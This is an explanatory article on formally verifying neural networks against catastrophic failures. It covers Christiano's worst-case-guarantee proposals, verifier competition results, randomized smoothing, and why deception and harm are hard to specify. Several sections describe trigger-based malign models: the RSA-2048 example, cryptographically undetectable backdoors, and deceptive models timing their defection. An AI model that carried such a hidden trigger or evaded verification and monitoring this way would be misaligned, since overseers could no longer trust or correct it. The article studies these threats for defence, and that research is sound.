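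Acting on what inspectors find can make matters worse, because repeatedly training away every failure developers understand may leave only the failures they do not understand. Christiano advised developers who are unsure of their methods to treat a single catastrophic tendency as a near miss and seriously rework the project, rather than train the tendency away and carry on.

### Attacks and proofs

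A proof would cover failures that no adversary can produce and no inspector has noticed. Christiano named two obstacles, complexity and specification. Proving anything about a model that does interesting computation is extremely hard, and it is unclear what to prove. He wrote that specification looked at first sight "more like an unfixable deal-breaker."

He was more hopeful about complexity, for two reasons. Developers can train a model to be easier to verify, as work on certified training was starting to show. They may also need to prove only an easy property that the model satisfies with slack, or by a wide margin. Slack helps with the two-neuron network from the previous section, whose output never exceeds 2. Interval bounds are enough to prove that the output stays below 5, but proving that it stays below 2.5 required case splits. If a model can satisfy "never fails malignly" with similar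 slack, verification might add little to the work of training it for a difficult task. This is far from certain, because a verifier might have to consult the specification many more times than training does, especially in a complex environment, and each consultation takes a long time if the specification is a slow and careful overseer.

Limiting the guarantee to malign failures therefore makes the property easier to satisfy but no easier to write down. An unintended goal has no unit comparable to the feet and radians used in the requirements for the aircraft networks.

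Christiano connected verification to adversarial training through duality, an idea from optimization. Many problems of finding the largest possible value have a dual, which is the problem of finding the smallest provable upper limit on that value. Here the adversary tries to solve the original, or primal, problem by finding an input on which the system behaves badly. The dual problem is to find a proof that no such input exists. The most direct proof would list every input and show that each one is safe, but it would be far too long to write out. Kohli and colleagues use the same structure in DeepMind's verifier, which frames verification as a search for the largest violation of a property and uses duality to make that search tractable.

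A shorter proof is possible if the adversary gets more freedom. In the two-neuron network, the linear bounds gave a short proof that the output is at most 3. Under these bounds, the adversary may choose the neurons' outputs as well as the input, as long as each output stays within its bounding lines. At the input (1, 0), this lets the adversary reach a total of 3, so the best attack and the best proof under these rules give the same value. The adversary can't reach 3.5, so the short proof shows that the output stays below 3.5. The output also stays below 2.5, but the short proof can't show this because the adversary can exceed 2.5 with neuron outputs that no real input could produce.

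Christiano described several kinds of proof in these terms:

| Form of proof | What counts as an attack |
|---|---|
| List of all inputs | A real input on which the system fails |
| Some linear programming proofs | A failure of an extrapolated version of the model |
| Sum-of-squares proofs, which write a quantity as a sum of squares to show that it is never negative | A "pseudodistribution" over inputs, which passes some of the checks that a real probability distribution would pass |
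| First-order logic | Any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains a failure |

In each of the last three rows, the adversary has at least as much freedom as in the first, so defeating it also rules out every real attack. An attack under the wider rules can also be much easier to find than a real one.

Christiano also drew on this view to suggest a way to use verification without a written specification, alongside two other proposals for building a specification from a model of the overseer. Developers could extend the overseer's judgement to the wider set of attacks and then train an adversary to search that set. The result would have only a statistical meaning, so they would give up the traditional certificate. The extended judge would also have to assess impossible situations without rejecting good models.

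### Would a verifier catch the RSA-2048 model?

A sound verifier would never certify this model. RSA-2048 is known not to be prime, so an input that contains its factors exists, and the claim that the model behaves well on every input is false. Refuting the claim with a verifier is much harder, because a complete verifier would have to return a counterexample, which would contain the factors. A ReLU network can check the factors on inputs made of zeros and ones, because ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 only when a and b are both 1, and multiplication circuits consist of simple operations like this one. A fast complete verifier for such networks would therefore be a fast method of factoring. In practice, the verifier would run out of time and return "unknown".

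If we replace RSA-2048 in the third step with a prime number of the same length, the model never behaves badly, because no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to a prime. A verifier that works by splitting cases would probably run out of time again, and so return the same result for this safe model as for the dangerous one.

Number theory can separate these two cases. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4. If 15 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 15 must have factors, though the calculation does not reveal what they are. Similar tests work for numbers with hundreds of digits, and other efficient methods can prove that a large number is prime. Using these methods, a prover could show that a bad input exists for the first model, without producing it, and that none exists for the second. But it would first have to recognise that the model's weights are testing for factors, which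 requires the kind of understanding that transparency is supposed to provide.

Even a full understanding of a model is not always enough to determine whether it can behave badly. SHA-512 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 512 bits. Suppose a model behaves badly only when SHA-512 turns its input into 512 zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such inputs exist, but nobody has proved it, and finding one by trial and error would take around 2⁵¹² attempts. There is no known feasible way to prove the model safe or to find an input that makes it fail.

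The adversary with wider powers can set the result of the hidden check to "yes" and observe the misbehavior, without factoring or unscrambling anything. This detects the RSA-2048 model, but it also wrongly flags the harmless version with the prime, because it forces a result that no real input could produce. It could also wrongly flag a well-behaved model that contains machinery for predicting what a hostile opponent would do. If the check is spread across the network in a disguised form, there may be no single result to set.

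In all of these cases, verification and adversarial training fail differently. When adversarial training misses a bad input, the model still goes into use. A verifier that fails returns "unknown", and developers who release only certified models would then keep the model out of use. They can discard it and train another without determining what it would do. This policy is practical only if some of the models that a verifier can certify are also capable enough to be worth using.

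## How large a network can be verified, and what sets the limit?

Verifiers have proved local robustness properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and offsets learned in training), but they still fail on many properties of networks with fewer than 100,000. Size alone is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, because the result also depends on the number of inputs that vary, the kinds of layers, the training method and the margin by which the property holds.

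### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its organizers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool scores if it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample in time. The time limits within one benchmark should not total more than six hours, so most are short, such as 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property and 20 seconds per instance for a set of sentence classifiers.

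Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances, including image classifiers, malware detectors, database components, a power-grid model and controllers for aircraft. α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds, tuned slopes and branch and bound described earlier, came first. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

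Progress since 2017 is clearest on ACAS Xu, where Reluplex took days to check some properties and left a few cases unresolved. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances in the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN often took only about two seconds per instance.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Varying inputs | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
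| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

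The lattice networks are large but have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input square into small pieces. The 18 VGG-16 properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, but they use attention, the core operation of current language models. Attention multiplies computed values together and is much harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformers' designers had already reduced them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the designers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed the instances that plain CROWN could settle. On the traffic signs, all of α,β-CROWN's successes were counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

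A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks and 9 additional ones in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN also won that year, and the largest network was the same VGG-16, in a benchmark that dates from 2022. Since 2022, the competition has added tools and kinds of properties, but no larger network. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), describes OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

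### How reliable are the verifiers?

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The organizers recorded 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate was an early prototype with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure the rate of false proofs.

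False proofs are also hard to catch, because the organizers do not know the right answer for most instances and reject a proof only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if none of them violates it. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, since the search can miss the worst input, but the organizers marked only two of SobolBox's answers as incorrect.

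A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This may be a real advance, but it needs caution because the benchmark's designers had removed almost every instance with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

SoundnessBench tests verifiers for false proofs by planting counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result came from this benchmark, as did eight of NeuralSAT's. A more thorough remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require a checkable certificate for every claimed proof.

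### Memory

Standard verifiers need a network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting this data between two GPUs.

The first method splits both the weights and the coefficients across processors. On a network with a single very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. But in deeper networks it had to replace some inner bounds with intervals, which severely loosened the bounds, as described earlier. The second method stores half of the weights on each processor and reassembles each layer just before use. It produced exactly the same bounds as a single processor and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer.

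Neither method removes the memory bottleneck in branch and bound, where the verifier stores a separate set of slopes for every case it is working on. One digit-reading network had about 1.5 megabytes of weights, but its slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights saved nothing. Working on 512 cases at a time instead of 4,096 reduced peak memory from 1,537 to 212 megabytes. Smaller batches therefore save memory but take longer, and the verifier still has to check all the cases.

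### Why the worst case is hard

In their proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues show that a verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

A small network can encode any such formula. In one version of the construction, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

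1. Each clause gets a neuron that is positive when the clause fails. For the clause above, the neuron computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). This is 1 if x₂ is true and the other two are false, and 0 for every other choice of true and false.
2. The first output adds up all the clause neurons, so it is zero only if every clause holds.
3. Each variable x gets two more neurons, which together compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). The result is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
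4. The second output adds up these results, so it is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The verifier then has to prove that the two outputs are never both zero. A counterexample is a solution to the formula, and a proof shows that none exists. Without the third step, setting every input to ½ would make all the clause neurons zero, and every formula would appear to have a solution.

A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v neurons, so the translation is quick. A fast complete verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and through it thousands of scheduling, routing and design problems for which no one has found a fast method. Approximate answers can be hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers the smallest total change to an input that alters a network's answer. It proves that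 no fast algorithm can estimate the size of this change to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for every network with n neurons, unless 3-SAT and these other problems have fast solutions. Bollig's lecture notes include an undecidability result for recurrent networks, which process sequences of any length, meaning that no algorithm can answer the verification question in every case.

These theorems apply to the hardest cases, so they can't be used to predict how long a particular instance will take. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. The theorems do not apply to incomplete verifiers.

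### Bounds that loosen with depth

Bounds tend to get looser as networks get deeper. For example, if a layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), applying it twice doubles both numbers, so ten such layers turn inputs between −1 and 1 into outputs between −32 and 32. Interval bounds double at every layer and give a range of −1,024 to 1,024. Linear bounds are exact in this example, but every undecided ReLU adds slack that later layers can amplify.

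Better lines around each ReLU can reduce this slack only up to a point. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied methods that relax each neuron separately. The tightest such relaxation of a ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by CROWN's upper line and below by the ReLU's two straight pieces, extended. CROWN and many related methods only approximate the best bound that these triangles allow. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 processor-years to compute that bound exactly for networks trained on digits and small photographs. This hardly narrowed the gap between the properties they could prove and the failures that attacks could find.

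The same problem keeps the upper bound at 3 in the two-neuron example. A verifier can get past this barrier by splitting cases or by using constraints that link several neurons, and α,β-CROWN does both. Comparing it with SuperSimple, a minimal tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, gives a rough idea of how much this helps. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, although SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor and did not produce results on every benchmark.

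### The accuracy cost of certified training

Certified training avoids some of these difficulties by producing networks whose bounds are tight, but it makes them less accurate. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six networks that its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, describes as state of the art. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains larger ones in 200. An image counts towards certified accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and α,β-CROWN proves within 1,000 seconds that no permitted alteration to the image changes the classification.

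| Dataset and largest change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
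| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks trained without a robustness guarantee exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Requiring a guarantee against even pixel changes of 2/255, which people can barely see, lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points, and requiring one against changes of 8/255 lowers it by nearly forty.

In the first two rows, the wide network is more accurate, but its certified accuracy is lower because the verifier ran out of time more than twice as often. If all the unresolved properties were true, its certified accuracy would be about 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but nobody can currently prove it with a reasonable amount of computation. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major obstacle to progress in certified training.

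### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add its terms in a different order can therefore give different outputs, and a property that holds for real numbers can fail on an actual machine.

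In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to find inputs that fooled neural networks, even though a complete verifier had declared the networks robust around those inputs.

Rounding also makes it difficult to judge counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it with an input just outside the permitted set. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers don't use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that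 runs the network.

Some verifiers, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, account for rounding in their bounds. A property proved in exact arithmetic also holds on the machine if its margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error, but the proof then has to include a bound on that error for the hardware and software in use.

### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) modify the classifier so that they can establish its robustness by running it many times instead of analysing its weights.

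Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs f on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Suppose that f returns class A on a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than one half. Then g returns A for every input within a distance R of x, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. The full formula also uses the probability of the second most common class and can give a larger radius.

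The proof is based on the worst possible arrangement of f's answers. Moving x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, class A loses votes fastest if it occupies everything on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. If A starts with a fraction p of the votes, this boundary lies σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud. A keeps more than half of the votes until the centre reaches the boundary.

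The method scales because it only runs f, and the proof does not depend on f's size or architecture. Cohen and colleagues certified a classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs, with a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this figure to 71% by removing most of the noise with an existing image-generation model before applying an existing classifier. The two models together had more than 800 million parameters, about six times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP.

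However, the certificate is only probabilistic. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the formula for a clean test run from the first section gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy.

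The certified changes are also small. The radius measures the combined change to all 150,528 colour values of a photograph, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a combined change of 0.5 alters each value by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The guarantee also covers only g, which has to run the underlying network f many times for each answer. On its own, f is as vulnerable as before.

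### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptography sets another kind of limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer to almost any input by slightly altering that input.

Their first construction works for any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input, much like the check for factors in Christiano's RSA-2048 example. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only run the modified network has no practical way to find an input on which its output differs from the original's. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the check.

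The second construction remains hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but it covers fewer training methods. Its main version applies to random Fourier features, a method that chooses the first layer's weights at random and trains only what comes after. The dishonest company draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern that only the key reveals. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption, is hard to solve. A similar construction, under a different hardness assumption, covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons.

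This has a direct consequence for verifiers of local robustness:

1. Suppose that a verifier is sound and efficient, and checks for changes at least as large as those the backdoor uses.
2. In a backdoored network, almost every input has a close neighbour that receives a different answer. A sound verifier cannot certify robustness around such inputs.
3. Suppose that the verifier certified robustness around typical inputs for 10% of honestly trained networks. Anyone could then use it as a test, because a network that passed would almost certainly be honest.
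4. Such a test would detect the difference that is supposed to be undetectable. The verifier must therefore reject almost all honest networks too, including any that really are robust.

The argument does not apply to verifiers that may take exponential time. It also requires a dishonest company that controls the random choices made in training. If those choices came from a trusted source, and the client could check that the company had used them and followed the agreed procedure, the company could not plant this backdoor. The second construction does not cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, which includes most networks in use. Randomized smoothing is compatible with the result because it certifies the averaged classifier, in which the noise can make the backdoor ineffective.

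### Can developers choose the easy cases?

The theorems don't rule out Christiano's hope that developers can train a network to be verifiable and then prove only an easy property that holds with slack. NP-completeness means only that some networks are hard to verify, and the backdoor result concerns networks from particular training methods. Training for certification produces different networks, and if most of these pass the verifier, a backdoored version that violates the property will be noticeable because it fails verification.

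Some evidence from VNN-COMP supports him. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network represents a function, and training can influence that. In another example, the verifier left only 1.3% of properties unresolved for the CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, even though the permitted changes were four times as large as for the 2/255 networks.

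Researchers have also verified some properties that cover much more than the neighbourhood of one input. In one benchmark, small networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters serve as safety certificates for simulated control tasks, and the property must hold in every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances of a stability property for a simulated quadrotor's controller, and the property held in 68 of them. These systems have at most six inputs, and their designers could state the requirement mathematically.

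The results on image classifiers are less encouraging. After about eight years of research on certified training, the best network in the table reaches a certified accuracy of only 66% on ten classes for changes of 2/255, and it lost some ordinary accuracy in the process. Resistance to such changes seems like an easy property with plenty of slack, since they make no difference to a person identifying the object. The cause may be current training methods, or the bounds may force networks to compute simpler functions than the task requires. Christiano's hope depends on capable networks becoming easy to verify without losing their abilities, and so far that has worked much better for small controllers than for vision. Nobody has measured how much slack a capable model would have on "never fails malignly", because nobody has put that property in a form that a verifier can use.

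## Why is acceptable behaviour so hard to specify?

Even with enough computing power to run a language model on every possible input, a verifier would still need a test for whether each reply is acceptable. For the collision-avoidance networks, that test is a comparison of five scores. Nobody has written an equivalent test for "the assistant does not deceive the user".

Christiano separated these two problems in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He assumed an oracle that can label any record of a system's observations and actions as catastrophic or not. Given unlimited queries to the oracle, developers could make a system safe with a simple loop:

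1. Run the system in every possible environment and show each record to the oracle.
2. If the oracle labels a record catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again.
3. Stop when a full search finds nothing.

The loop ends after a limited number of corrections if the system learns competently. Christiano called the exponential search in the first step the big problem. Unlimited computing power would solve it, but the developers would still need the oracle. A human could serve as the oracle for a weak system, but a powerful system would need a stronger overseer, which amplification is meant to supply.

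The oracle also has to determine which situations count. Christiano wanted it to label a record catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that the system should have been able to handle. In a specification, the first condition belongs to the property P and the second to the input set X.

In *Alignment Newsletter #43*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah (2019) explained why judging outcomes is not enough. If the environment can do anything a computer can, and the oracle judges only outcomes, then every system fails, because some environment will produce a catastrophe whatever the system does. For example, a stranger might poison the user's dinner while the assistant is helping with a spreadsheet. Developers must either limit what the environment can do or find an oracle that also judges the system's actions, for instance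 by checking whether they would knowably cause harm.

### From distances to meanings

Local robustness comes down to comparing numbers, and everything the verifier needs is in the network's inputs and outputs.

Deception is hard to specify because a definition has to cover facts outside the conversation, what the model has worked out internally, and what the user will later believe and do. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a payment went through, and it answers yes. If the bank reversed the payment a minute ago and the assistant had no way to know, the answer is an honest mistake. If the assistant had already processed the reversal notice, the same answer may be a lie. Even a literally true answer, such as "The bank accepted the payment", could deceive, because the user will conclude that the money arrived. Some newer research programmes try to capture part of this by stating specifications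 over a mathematical model of the world.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, contrasts tasks that designers can describe precisely with tasks whose intentions are hard to express mathematically. Its example of the first kind is picking the image tiles that contain a traffic light. Verification needs a more precise description than this, because "contains a traffic light" is clear to a person but, like Bollig's dogs, is not yet a condition on pixels. The paper also recalls King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. A proof has the same limitation, since it holds for the property as written, even if nobody wanted that property.

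### An assistant that must never help with a poisoning

Suppose developers want to prove that a text assistant never helps anyone poison another person. This rule is hard to specify, even though hardly anyone would dispute it on ethical grounds.

The developers might start with a rule about words, requiring that no reply contain both a quantity and a substance from a list of poisons. This rule is formal, and a short program can check it. But it blocks the answer to a parent who needs to know whether the number of tablets a child has swallowed is dangerous. It also allows a harmful reply that refers to the substance by a nickname or as "the bottle under the sink", or that spreads the instructions over several messages.

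A longer list catches more of the harmful replies but also blocks more of the useful ones. An exception for emergencies allows an answer to the parent, but also to any poisoner who describes an emergency. The two might type the same question, and then no rule about the text can treat them differently. The developers would have to weigh the risk of helping a poisoner against the risk of refusing a parent.

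A rule that can be checked quickly doesn't need a verifier, because a filter can check each reply and replace any forbidden one with a refusal. This guarantees that the rule holds whatever the network computes. A proof about the network becomes useful when the check is too slow to run on every reply.

The developers could instead train a second network, C, on examples of harmful and harmless replies. C gives each pair of request and reply a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as harmful. If M is the assistant, the two networks together form one larger network, and the property to prove is

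C(x, M(x)) ≤ 0.5 for every x in X.

This has the same form as the bound on the two-neuron network, so the property is formal. But a proof of it concerns the classifier's verdicts, and these can differ from the truth:

| | C flags the reply | C does not flag the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply helps a poisoner** | excluded by the proof | still possible |
| **Reply is harmless** | excluded by the proof | still possible |

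The proof rules out only the replies that C flags. Some of these are harmless, such as the advice to the parent, and M could still give a harmful reply that C misses. Evidence of how often C misses harmful replies comes from testing. If C catches all 3,000 harmful replies in a test, then by the rule of three it could still miss as many as one in a thousand replies of the same kind. The worst-case guarantee for M therefore depends on an average-case estimate of C's miss rate.

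The two networks can also make the same mistakes. Suppose both were trained on similar text that included no requests disguising a poisoning as a recipe for a traditional dish. M answers such a request as if it were about cooking, and C scores the answer as cooking. The verifier proves the property for this input because the networks agree, even though both are wrong. Training M until the proof succeeds can make this worse, since it removes only the harmful replies that C detects.

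False alarms can prevent a proof. If X contains every possible string, much of it will be nonsense, and some of that may push C's score above 0.5 even when M's reply is a plain refusal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that machine learning systems are exploitable by default, and that most alignment schemes depend on helper systems like C to train or validate the main one. Developers could restrict X to sensible requests, but would then need a formal definition of "sensible".

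### A slow model of the overseer

Christiano proposed three ways around the problem, one of which is to use the overseer's judgement as the specification. Having a human overseer judge individual replies is not enough, because a single unchecked reply could be catastrophic. To prove something about all replies, a verifier needs a version of the overseer whose internal workings it can analyse, such as a network trained to predict the overseer's verdicts.

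This network can be wrong in the same ways as C, and Christiano acknowledged that the move only shifts the problem from the overseer to the model of the overseer. He saw a benefit in being able to use a very slow overseer model, since the assistant does not need that model after release. If judging a reply took an hour of computing, a service that sends a million replies a day would need more than 40,000 machines running around the clock to filter them all. With a proof, developers would need the slow model only before release, and they would get a fast model that is as reliable as the slow one.

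The proposal assumes that a slower model is more reliable in the worst case. This is plausible for errors made in haste, since a judge with an hour can look up every ingredient in a recipe and consider how they combine. It is less plausible for errors that persist after more thought, such as a false belief that the model learned from its training data.

The verifier also has to analyse the slow model's computation. If C performs thousands of times as many operations as M, then C makes up nearly all of the network to be verified, and bounds tend to loosen as networks get deeper. The developers would have to make both M and C easy to verify, without losing the careful judgement that was the reason for making C slow.

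### Trusted models through amplification

Christiano's second proposal uses the fact that amplification builds the overseer out of many copies of something simpler. If developers have a trusted model of one copy, they can combine many of them to get a trusted model of the overseer. Verification would then carry the trust from each generation of models to the next:

1. Start with a weak model that the developers trust.
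2. Combine many copies of it into a model of an overseer.
3. Train a stronger model, and verify that it never gives a reply that this overseer would judge catastrophic.
4. Treat the stronger model as trusted, and return to step 2.

In the poisoning example, the weak model might answer only narrow questions, such as whether two household products are dangerous together. An overseer made of many copies of that model could combine those answers to judge a long set of instructions.

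The verification in step 3 cannot provide the trust that step 1 requires. Christiano suggested limiting the first model to a small range of questions, using weaker models, for which guarantees are easier to obtain, or replacing the human with an explicit, simple core of reasoning. In a later newsletter, Shah summarised William Saunders's example of such a core, a lookup table that answers simple questions. Developers might trust the table because they have proved theorems about it or know how the team created it. A table is certainly easier to check than a network, but it is much less clear that any number of simple answers would add up to sound judgement about whether someone is being deceived.

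Later rounds could also fail. Step 3 shows that the stronger model never does anything the overseer would judge catastrophic. In the next round, however, the developers rely on this model to judge others, and a model can behave acceptably without being a good enough judge. A model that makes honest mistakes is acceptable by Christiano's standard, but an overseer built from copies of it could overlook a poisoning.

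Even rare mistakes become likely when many copies of a model are running. If 1,000 copies each answer one question, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. Christiano discussed reducing such errors by having several copies decide each answer together. If three copies vote on a question with one right answer, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. This calculation assumes independent errors, and voting would not help with a mistake that all the copies share. Voting also works poorly for questions with many good answers, because two reliable copies may disagree and leave the faulty one with the deciding vote.

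### Extending a catastrophe-checker

In the third proposal, which follows from the primal-dual view, developers extend a catastrophe-checker to the impossible situations that a relaxation allows and train an adversary to search those situations.

A language model's choice of a word can be represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen word. A linear relaxation might allow fractions, so the adversary could produce a reply that is half "call an ambulance" and half instructions for a poisoning. No user could receive this reply, and it isn't obvious whether it is harmful, but the extended checker still has to return an answer.

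If the checker flags every such mixture, a good model may fail, because loose bounds allow mixtures almost everywhere. If it passes every mixture, the adversary gains nothing from its extra freedom and must again find a real harmful input. The proposal assumes that some rule between these extremes makes the search easier and still lets good models pass, and that the adversary searches well. Christiano did not describe such a checker in detail. Shah wrote that he could see some ways of using one but did not understand the specific method Christiano had in mind.

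The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm. The researchers attach a catastrophe detector to the assistant and try to estimate the probability that the combined network reports a catastrophe, without finding an input that causes one. They expect their methods to be instances of relaxed adversarial training.

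An estimate requires less of the detector than a proof does. The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching each kind of catastrophe, and some useful assistant must almost never trigger it. The researchers argue that a deceptive model would occasionally misjudge when it was safe to act, so its estimated risk could be higher than an honest model's even if the detector were imperfect. The two requirements resemble Christiano's conditions for acceptability, and the researchers write that they do not currently know how to build a detector that meets them.

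Christiano found none of his three proposals satisfactory on its own. He expected partial solutions that developers would have to combine with other approaches.

### The exchange under Christiano's post

In a comment under the post, Shah objected that specification looked like a deal-breaker for the plan unless developers combined verification with other methods, because people cannot write down a good specification of what they want from an AI system. He accepted that verification could in principle pass guarantees from one model to another, but he expected this to require a lot of resources. Verifiers usually rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, which a slow and careful overseer cannot provide. Developers would also have to extend the overseer's judgement to all possible inputs after consulting it on relatively few.

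Christiano replied to the point about computation by arguing that a specification that runs faster than the model brings little benefit, because the verifier has to deal with the model anyway. In this case, he said, the specification would run somewhat slower than the model, so verification should become somewhat slower too. Shah agreed and said he had probably been imagining a very fast model.

He then restated his concern in terms of queries to the model and the specification. His intuition was that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio grows with the complexity of the environment. He conceded that the argument is weaker if the training data already cover every situation the environment can produce, although training would then take many more queries.

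Christiano answered that this need not hold if the property is easy and the task is hard. He counted a property as easy if a random model satisfies it, or if any given model is close to one that does. The poisoning rule is arguably easy in this sense, because a network with random weights produces gibberish that helps nobody, and a capable assistant might need only small changes to refuse the dangerous requests. Shah agreed that his own point about queries does not always hold and so is not a clear obstruction.

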